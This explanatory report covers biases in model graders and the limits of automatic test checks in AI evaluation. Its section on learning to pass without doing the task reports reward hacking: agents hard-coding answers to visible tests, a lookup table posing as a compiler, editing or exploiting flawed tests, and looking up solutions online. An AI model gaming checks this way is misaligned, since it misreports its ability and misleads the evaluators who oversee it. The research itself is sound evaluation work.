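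A split verdict is not necessarily evidence that two outputs are equally good. When Zarei and colleagues made their graders choose a winner, between 24% and 53% of pairs split, depending on the grader and layout. The summaries in split pairs were hardly more alike than those in the other pairs (average similarity 0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical), although all the summaries were so similar that this comparison could show little difference. Separately, Gao and colleagues found that their graders were not systematically less consistent on the translations that divided human annotators.

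Letting the grader call a tie doesn't reliably help either. In six of the eight combinations that Zarei and colleagues tested, it made verdicts less consistent. Without ties, GPT-5-mini, shown the article first, changed its verdict on 27% of pairs when the order was swapped. With ties allowed, it picked the same position in both orders on only 13% of pairs, but on another 26% it called a tie in one order and not in the other.

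In the most consistent method, graders wrote an analysis of each summary on four separate criteria before comparing the summaries, and they could call ties. This cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44–65% compared with judging by criterion without written analysis or ties. However, graders picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, because they called most of the rest ties both times. Reports of high consistency should therefore also state how often the grader picked a winner.

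Evaluators can also estimate the bias within the Bradley–Terry model by adding a constant $\kappa$ for the output shown first. According to *DIAL* (2026), which applies the idea to model graders, statisticians were already doing this in the 1970s. If output $i$ comes first,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j + \kappa))}$$

Xu and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at −0.84 for GPT-4o-mini, which means it would choose the first of two equally good answers only 30% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a $\kappa$ of +1.42 and would choose the first about 80% of the time. Position bias matters most when outputs are close in quality. Sonnet's verdicts still identified the five best answers in every set of 30 because those answers were clearly better than the rest.

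The bias can also differ between kinds of judgement, which a single $\kappa$ can't capture. In *PRIMEAPE*, the bias towards the first output was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness.

### Length and formatting

Longer outputs win more often, whether people or models do the judging. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared chat models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Zarei and colleagues' model graders picked the longer of two summaries 74% of the time.

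Comparing how much models and people favour longer answers requires both to judge the same pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For judgments of overall quality, the gap disappeared when the lengths were within 25% of each other and reached 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long. But people may also favour length too much, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard here.

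Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, one of which included authoritative-sounding phrases that added no information. The model always chose the answer with those phrases. Padding alone doesn't explain this preference, because the model marked answers down when they were padded with obvious filler. It also always preferred a version with headings and other formatting to a plain one.

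Arena and similar sites correct for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots))}$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two outputs in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, measured in standard deviations. The program fits the coefficients $\gamma$ together with the scores. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplies an output's odds of winning by $\exp(\gamma)$.

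In 2024, Arena published a length coefficient of 0.249. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and each of A's answers is one standard deviation longer than B's. A's odds of winning are 1.5. Dividing them by $\exp(0.249)$, or 1.28, leaves 1.17, which gives A a predicted win rate of only 54% if the answers were equally long. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025.

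The coefficients are easy to misread because the features tend to occur together. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much one standard deviation more of each formatting feature raised the odds of winning a human vote on Compar:IA:

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
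| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an 11% increase in the odds gives the one with more bold text a 52.6% chance of winning. We can't tell from these figures what would happen if someone added bold text to a finished answer, since answers with more bold text may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Coefficients from different sites aren't directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference in each feature, while Arena divides that difference by the two outputs' total, so that 300 words against 100 counts the same as 3,000 against 1,000.

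Small effects on each vote can still rearrange a ranking. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places.

### When length is a merit

A longer answer may win because it covers more. In that case, correcting for length removes part of the quality the evaluation is supposed to measure.

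Xu and colleagues show that when an evaluator is ranking individual outputs, pairwise verdicts are not enough to determine whether the grader is biased toward long outputs or the long outputs are better. Let $s_i$ be the quality score of output $i$, $x_i$ its length, and $c$ the grader's bias per unit of length. The verdicts depend only on the sum $s_i + c x_i$, so subtracting any amount $\delta$ from $c$ and adding $\delta x_i$ to each output's score leaves every prediction unchanged. Both explanations therefore fit the data equally well. In their tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about which was right. Standard software still returns an answer because it has a built-in assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

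Rankings of systems provide slightly more evidence about the effect of length, since each system produces answers of many lengths. A program can check whether a system's longer answers win more often than its shorter ones, but it can't determine whether they win because graders like length or because the extra words were useful.

Correcting for length can improve a judge's results or make them worse. On a set of answers that researchers designed to look better than they were, adjusting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct verdicts from 58% to 86%. That adjustment used known correct verdicts. On machine-written summaries, where people scored longer ones higher, a correction made without known verdicts reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 52% to 43%.

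Defenders of style adjustment can argue that the adjusted score is useful even when length is a merit. A company that plans to tell its chatbot to be brief wants to know how systems compare at equal length, while someone who will use the default answers wants the raw ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They compared the two with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better.

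Showing graders a short and a long version of the same content measures the bias more directly. Both versions have the same quality, so $s_i$ cancels and any remaining preference must come from length or position. Adding such pairs steadily improved Xu and colleagues' estimate of $c$, while adding ordinary comparisons did not. The method requires lengthening an answer without improving it, which was easy for their lists of facts but could be difficult for a legal memo.

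The evaluator can also set a length limit before the outputs are written. Zarei and colleagues had each model revise its summary until its word count was close to a tenth of the article's. The longer summary then won 57% of the time instead of 74%. The winner was only about one word longer on average, so the remaining advantage presumably comes more from content than from length. A limit tests how well systems write to a given length, but people may not use them that way.

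### Self-preference

A model that rates its own outputs highly may be biased, or its outputs may be better. In Chae and colleagues' experiment on story elements, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference in these raw gaps disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

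Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's verdicts with people's on the same outputs and found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often. But in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, one answer refused an inappropriate request and the other didn't. Part of the gap may therefore come from GPT-5.1 and people judging refusals differently. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders favoured a related model by 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of GPT-4, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee favouritism.

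Even when a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, the reason may be simple confusion. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated confusion from favouritism with a control. They took questions that the grader had answered incorrectly and measured the probability that it would choose its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

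$$\Delta = P(\text{own wrong answer wins}) - P(\text{another model's wrong answer wins})$$

For tasks without a single correct answer, such as translation, other models decided which response was worse. The test covered 37,448 comparisons and repeated the set-ups of four earlier studies. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that those studies' methods would have reported also appeared in the control. With the control, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

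The average conceals large differences between graders and tasks:

| Grader | Task | Chose own wrong answer | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 |

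Self-preference was often strongest in the larger models. The last row uses Mahbub and Feng's design. Roytburg and colleagues tested three models with it, and two showed no excess. All these graders are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models favour themselves. The control would be just as useful for testing current models.

A grader can distort a ranking in its own favour even if it treats its own mistakes and other models' mistakes alike. Suppose models J and K each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and J compares each model's answers with correct ones. Both models fail 20 of the same questions, and each fails another 20 alone. J prefers a wrong answer 45% of the time on questions it failed and 5% of the time on the rest. J therefore gets 40 × 0.45 = 18 undeserved wins, while K gets only 20 × 0.45 + 20 × 0.05 = 10, because J rarely prefers wrong answers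 to questions it answered correctly. Roytburg and colleagues' control would rightly find no favouritism here, but J would still gain eight wins over an equally good rival. Keeping contestants off the judging panel prevents this advantage, whatever its cause.

If the panel includes several model families, the evaluator can instead add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for outputs from the grader's own family. The term measures how much more graders favor their own family's outputs than graders from other families do. With only one grader, this bias could not be separated from a real difference in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also records the probability the grader assigns to each answer's wording, to test whether familiar text explains part of the family preference.

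### Confident and persuasive wording

People often take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers told models to answer more or less assertively, and human annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. The instructions also changed more than tone, since models told to be less assertive refused far more often (refusal errors rose from 3.5% to 24%) and tended to give simpler answers. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the assertiveness of a model's wording had almost no relation to its internal certainty (a correlation of 0.064), so a firm tone was a very poor signal, at least for the models of that time.

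Recent model graders also favor answers with signs of authority. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave three graders pairs of answers with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. One answer in each pair also had source labels and other marks that looked like citations. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these marks 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.2%. Source labels had more effect than extra length. When one answer was plainly wrong, the graders still chose the right one at least 93% of the time.

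Zhao and colleagues found that increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and polish removed the unearned wins, but also made graders less likely to prefer a more complete answer. They tested this on 100 pairs of correct answers in which one answer had citations but omitted or weakened a necessary step of reasoning. Under the plain instructions, GPT-5.5 always chose the complete answer. Under the strictest, it chose that answer only 2% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 11%. The strictest instructions were deliberately extreme, but Claude had already dropped to 71.5% under a milder version that told it to put correctness first.

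A two-step method avoided most of this loss. A model first reduced each answer to a standard record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, without the citations, and the grader then compared the records. The commercial graders chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time. But the model already does part of the grading when it lists what is missing, and the method costs more than five times as much. The method would also be unsuitable for tasks that require good citations.

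To catch these errors, an evaluator has to check the grader's explanations against the outputs. In *PRIMEAPE*, two people read explanations from model graders without seeing the answers being compared. When the verdict was wrong, they could identify it from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict. Most explanations of wrong verdicts were thus coherent arguments for the wrong answer.

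These biases matter more when developers train systems on the verdicts. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chat model, received the human votes on it, and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to a reference model in the style-adjusted ratings. The model that gained most had lengthened its typical answer from 61 to 508 tokens (words or parts of words). Many 61-token answers were probably too short, so some of this gain may be real. But across the ten models, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19). One model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of confident wording, but it shows that human ratings can improve without a matching improvement in measured ability. A style correction fitted to old outputs may not suit outputs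 from models trained to win votes.

### Tests and corrections

| Bias | Test | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order on a sample of pairs, and repeat some pairs in the same order for comparison | Randomise the sides, or judge both orders and report how many verdicts split |
| Length | Compare a short and a long version of the same content | Set a length limit for every system, or publish scores with and without a length term |
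| Formatting | Compare the same text with and without headings, bold and lists | Show plain text if layout doesn't matter for the task, or publish scores with and without style terms |
| Self-preference | Replace the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer | Use graders from families with no output in the comparison |
| Confident wording | Compare firm and hesitant versions of the same answer, some with a planted error | Check the facts separately, and ask for one verdict on accuracy and another on presentation |

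## What automatic checks measure and what they miss

A program that adds up a column or runs a piece of code is not biased toward long answers, confident wording or the answer shown on the left. But each check measures something narrower than the quality people care about, and some checks that evaluators call automatic actually rely on a model's judgment.

### From exact match to model-scored rubrics

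| Kind of check | How it works | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the output with a stored answer | The memo's total is 48,210 | A correct answer written another way |
| Format or constraint | Measures a property of the output | The memo is under 400 words | Whether the content is any good |
| Unit tests | Run code on chosen inputs and compare the results | Slicing "hello" from 0 to 3 gives "hel" | Inputs that nobody chose |
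| Simulation | Puts the output to work in an artificial setting | A delivery schedule copes with a simulated week of orders | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
| Model-scored rubric item | A model decides whether the output meets a written criterion | The memo explains why costs rose | Whatever the model overlooks |

FrontierCode, the coding benchmark from Cognition, mixes several of these. One mechanical check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Other checks involve a model. If a solution's function names differ from those in the reference tests, a model can edit the tests to fit before a program runs them. A model also reads the change and scores its code quality, and a score above a set threshold counts as a pass. In the results, this pass looks the same as a passed unit test, but it is a judgement, which a model can make for the same bad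 reasons as any other verdict.

A true automatic check, run twice on the same output, should give the same result. Its errors are therefore almost all errors of validity.

The exceptions mostly come from the setup around the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests taken from the original human fix. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the problems because they don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because a test needs network access. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how well tests assess patches (proposed changes to code). In one, repairing the program that reads the test logs changed the recorded result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

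### False passes and false failures

A *false pass* is an output that passes a check but lacks the quality the check is meant to test. A *false failure* is an output that has the quality but fails the check. Suppose a program compares the total in the cost memo with the total in the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet's sum leaves out a row and the memo repeats it, the memo passes with the wrong total. If the program instead looks for the exact text "$48,210", it will fail a correct memo that says "48,210 dollars".

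Let $q$ be the share of a system's outputs that are really correct, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that pass, and $b$ the share of correct outputs that fail. The measured pass rate is

$$q(1-b) + (1-q)a$$

In a May 2026 audit reported by VentureBeat, the company Datacurve estimated that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, accept 8.5% of wrong patches ($a$) and reject 24% of correct ones ($b$). The audit covered only 30 tasks and relied on a model to decide which patches were correct, so the figures are rough. If they are right, a system that solves 80% of tasks will score 62.5%, one that solves 60% will score 49%, and a perfect one will score 76%.

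The better system still scores higher, but only because this calculation uses the same error rates for both. If the weaker system happened to name its functions the way the tests expect, so that only 5% of its correct work failed, it would score 60%, and a 20-point difference in ability would almost disappear from the scores.

### What reviewers find in code that passes

The emoji-slicing and Hypothesis tasks described earlier came from a set of 18 on which METR compared tests with manual review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, passed all of the human developer's tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none that was mergeable without changes.

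| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row shows a large difference. The one passing attempt with a faulty core function was a false pass in the strict sense. The tests were not designed to detect the other four problems, so passing was little evidence of whether an attempt had them, although four passing attempts are too few to rule out a moderate connection between passing and those problems.

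METR estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks. These are rough guesses by METR's own staff, who were not blind to the source and compared each attempt with the human version. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so code for a less demanding project might need less work.

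METR ran a larger and better-controlled study in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects said whether they would merge patches for 95 of its problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human patches. Of the model patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, though they may have recognised some of the human ones, which were already part of their projects.

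The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how erratic or strict the reviewing was, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

METR's figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests on average, while only about 23% both passed and won a maintainer's approval. Dividing by the human baseline raises the 23% to 33%. The remaining gap of 24 points means that about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers rejected some for style, but others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

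There is clearly a gap, but its size is much less certain because the correction for the baseline relies on 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. If the maintainers approved some human patches because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the real gap is smaller.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so its main analysis could show that the tests were too lenient but not that they were too strict. A good patch that failed an unfair test would lower both the model's test score and its merge rate.

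To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 problems. They found a valid patch for only one problem, or 3.7%. But with only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would have merged 19% of all the failing patches, the models' acceptance rate before the correction would have been about 31% instead of 23%. The assumption could also distort comparisons between models by undercounting valid patches from a model that tends to solve problems in unexpected ways.

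### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found more serious trouble with these tests when it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, February 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but it came from a fix for three bugs, and the tests checked all three.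 Another 5.1% had other flaws.

Wu and colleagues point out that 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. It still amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500, so a system that knew only what the descriptions said would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. METR's much lower figure of 3.7% doesn't contradict this, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

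OpenAI's other reason was that the answers were in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass an unfair test that other models fail, and so appear more skilled.

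Three people had checked every problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, and the flaws still got through. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of these were presumably easy to pass, because reviewers said the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks was a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

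### Stricter tests

Adding tests reduces false passes, but it can create false failures. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests, rather than the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 patches (7.8%) were faulty. A program also searched for inputs on which a patch and the original human fix behaved differently, and found them for 260 patches. Researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the problem description did not specify which behaviour was correct.

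*SWE-ABS* (2026) used a more aggressive method. It generated tests for code that the existing tests never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But when the researchers inspected an early version, they found that tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on incidental details of the human fix. They had to revise or remove those tests, which would otherwise have rejected some good patches.

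Evaluators can test a check for both kinds of error before using it. At Cognition, each task's author submits a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes, then a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. Doing the same for the cost memo takes a few minutes and would reveal the problem with looking for "$48,210".

### Rubrics scored by a model

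*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared the rubric scores that models and human experts gave to school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA.

The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. The alternatives broke the rubric into separate criteria, had a model rewrite it in more detail, or let a program tune the prompt automatically. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale, was:

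| Material | Whole rubric | Separate criteria | Rewritten rubric | Automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Breaking a judgement into small items makes it look more like a set of automatic checks, but it didn't make GPT-4.1 more accurate here. It may help weaker models when the list of criteria is long. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time. These graders are all old now, so current models might behave differently.

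Automatic tuning did badly. The program adjusted the prompt to do well on artificial examples, which one model had written and another had scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted those examples too closely and then did worse on real ones. The same problem matters for training.

They also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three grading the essays and three grading the biology answers. The non-experts' average errors were larger, at 15.9% on essays and 18.7% on biology. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage was 3 points on essays and 1.5 on biology, and the biology result could easily be chance. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. This is a reasonable argument for using it instead of non-experts, but it doesn't show that the model can replace experts, whose scores were treated as the correct answers throughout. The comparison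 also doesn't show whether a rubric or a pairwise choice works better.

### Learning to pass without doing the task

A false pass does limited harm when nobody is trying to produce one, but it is more serious when developers train a system to pass the check. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and a false pass earns the same reward as a real solution. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a special case of the false pass, in which the system exploits a weakness in the check instead of merely benefiting from one.

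*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, but tests that combined those features stayed hidden until the end. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded that compiler because it kept the candidate with the highest score on the visible tests.

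Such blatant cases were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't read the columns that another part had joined. The researchers call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for a solution that fails hidden tests and also copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. Both kinds of failure are equally bad for someone buying the database, but a developer needs to know whether the model is exploiting the tests or isn't good enough at the task.

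When agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Unfair tests can also encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents wrote test answers directly into their code on 22% to 44% of these nine, compared with at most 2% of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the faulty tests plausibly explain the difference, since an honest solution to some of the nine had almost no chance of passing.

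Hidden tests caught only some of the gaming. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed them with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. Four honest solutions from the three agents looked suspicious because they failed a single hidden test. Model graders that read the code did better, and two of them made no mistakes on the problems with fair tests, though the set contained only about a dozen real cases.

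A hidden test also loses its value once it influences which output the system submits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore uses a deliberately weak check for the training reward and a strict one only for auditing. Wu and colleagues describe a study that shows why this separation matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 problems, and 229 of them passed a set of model-written tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model used the model-written tests to revise its patches, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revisions added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the model-written ones.

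Agents can also game automatic checks by looking up the solution rather than exploiting the tests. In its comparison of 18 tasks, METR excluded attempts in which agents had looked up the human developer's solution online. Epoch AI now blocks network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the solution.

People find cases that the writers of automatic rules did not anticipate. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff first read the runs with suspiciously high scores. In the three groups of tasks where they found cheating, they then read every run and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Reviewers who read only the best results will therefore underestimate how often a system tries to cheat.

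The evaluator then has to decide how to score the runs where the system cheated, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

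An evaluator with less time can read a random sample of the outputs that passed. If a sample of 60 contains no false passes, the false-pass rate among all passing outputs is probably below 5%, provided the reader would recognise a false pass. Reading some of the failed outputs also helps, because a sample of passes can't reveal a test that rejects good work.

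## Ways of combining automatic checks with pairwise verdicts

Suppose two systems, A and B, each write the cost memo and its spreadsheet for 100 firms. A program checks whether each memo gives the correct total. Graders who haven't seen the program's results then pick the better output in each pair.

| Check result | Tasks | Graders prefer A | Graders prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60 | 20 | 40 |
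| Only A passes | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Neither passes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All tasks | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A gets more totals right, but graders like B's work better. Which system comes out ahead depends on how the evaluator combines the two kinds of evidence:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Report both results | A leads 80 to 70 on the check, and B leads 60 to 40 on preference |
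| Gate, then prefer | B wins 50 to 40, with 10 ties |
| Weighted sum | A leads only if the check has more than two thirds of the weight |
| Compare preference only where check results are equal | B wins 45 to 25 |
| Add a check term to the Bradley–Terry model | B would win about 62% of pairs with equal check results |

### Reporting both results

Publishing the results of the automatic checks and the pairwise verdicts side by side lets readers weigh them according to their own needs. A firm that sends memos to clients without reading them first needs correct totals, while a firm whose accountants recheck every sum may prefer the system that writes more clearly. But this approach gives no overall winner when the two results conflict, as they do here. It works best when one system trails another on both measures, because then hardly anyone has a reason to choose the trailing system.

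The two headline figures also don't show which tasks gave B its lead. Graders could have split evenly on the 60 tasks that both systems passed and still preferred B by 60 to 40 overall, if they had chosen B on 30 of the other 40 tasks. B's lead would then have come entirely from tasks where at least one system's total was wrong. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the full table of counts, which also lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

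### Letting the checks go first

Under a *gate*, an output that passes beats one that fails, and graders' preferences count only when both pass. A wins 40 tasks, including 20 that it alone passed and 20 that both passed and where graders preferred A. B wins 50, including 10 that it alone passed and 40 where graders preferred it. The 10 tasks that neither passed are ties. Grading also costs less, because only the 60 pairs where both outputs passed need a grader.

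The gate treats a failed output as worthless. That is reasonable if nobody will check the memo before a client reads it, but harsh if the total is wrong by a rounding error. A mistake in the check can also turn a win into a loss. Suppose B failed five tasks that A passed, but only because the program didn't recognise correct totals written in the form "48,210 dollars", and graders preferred B's memo on all five. Correcting the check would change the result from 50–40 to 55–35 in B's favour.

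A gate puts correctness first within each task, but not across the whole evaluation. B loses one task for each wrong total, but A can also lose a task for a slightly awkward paragraph. B therefore wins despite getting ten more totals wrong. An evaluator who thinks no amount of good writing can make up for wrong totals should compare pass rates first, and use preference only to separate systems with about equal pass rates.

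An evaluator with several checks has to decide which ones belong in the gate. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Vibe Checker*) added instructions to programming tasks, such as keeping lines under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function, and used a program to check whether models followed them. Claude 4 Opus followed the instruction 88.8% of the time when given one, but followed all of them only 46.8% of the time when given five. No other model did better with five. A gate that required all five would have rejected more than half of Claude 4 Opus's work, some of it presumably because a line was a few characters too long.

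Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode combines a gate on only the most serious criteria, a weighted sum and side-by-side reporting. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, and other submissions receive a weighted rubric score. Attempts that looked up a solution online also score zero. The benchmark averages five attempts at each task, so if all five earned 0.9 on the rubric but two failed a blocker, the average would be 0.54. Cognition separately reports how many submissions pass outright.

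The second stage is useful because METR's study found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. But the gate is reliable only if its blockers are accurate. Cognition had maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task, and reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The rate of false failures matters at least as much for a blocker, because each one reduces the whole score to zero. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026.

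### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets good writing make up for some errors. If the check has weight $w$ and preference has the rest, the scores are

$$A = 0.8w + 0.4(1-w), \qquad B = 0.7w + 0.6(1-w)$$

A leads when $0.1w > 0.2(1-w)$, which means $w$ must be above two thirds. With equal weights, B leads by 0.65 to 0.60.

The weight determines how many preferred memos count as much as one correct total. A passes the check on 10 more tasks, and graders prefer B on 20 more tasks, so A leads only if a pass counts for more than two preferences. An evaluator can sometimes choose the weight by estimating how much time each kind of flaw wastes. If a wrong total takes an hour to correct and a less readable memo wastes 20 minutes, A's extra passes save 600 minutes and B's better writing saves 400, so A is better. If a less readable memo wastes 40 minutes, B's writing saves 800 minutes, so B is better.

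A weight means little unless the evaluator also states the scales of the scores. If each preferred memo earned half a point instead of a full point, B's lead on preference would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, and A would lead with any check weight above one half. A score that varies much more than another therefore has more influence on the result, even when both have equal weight.

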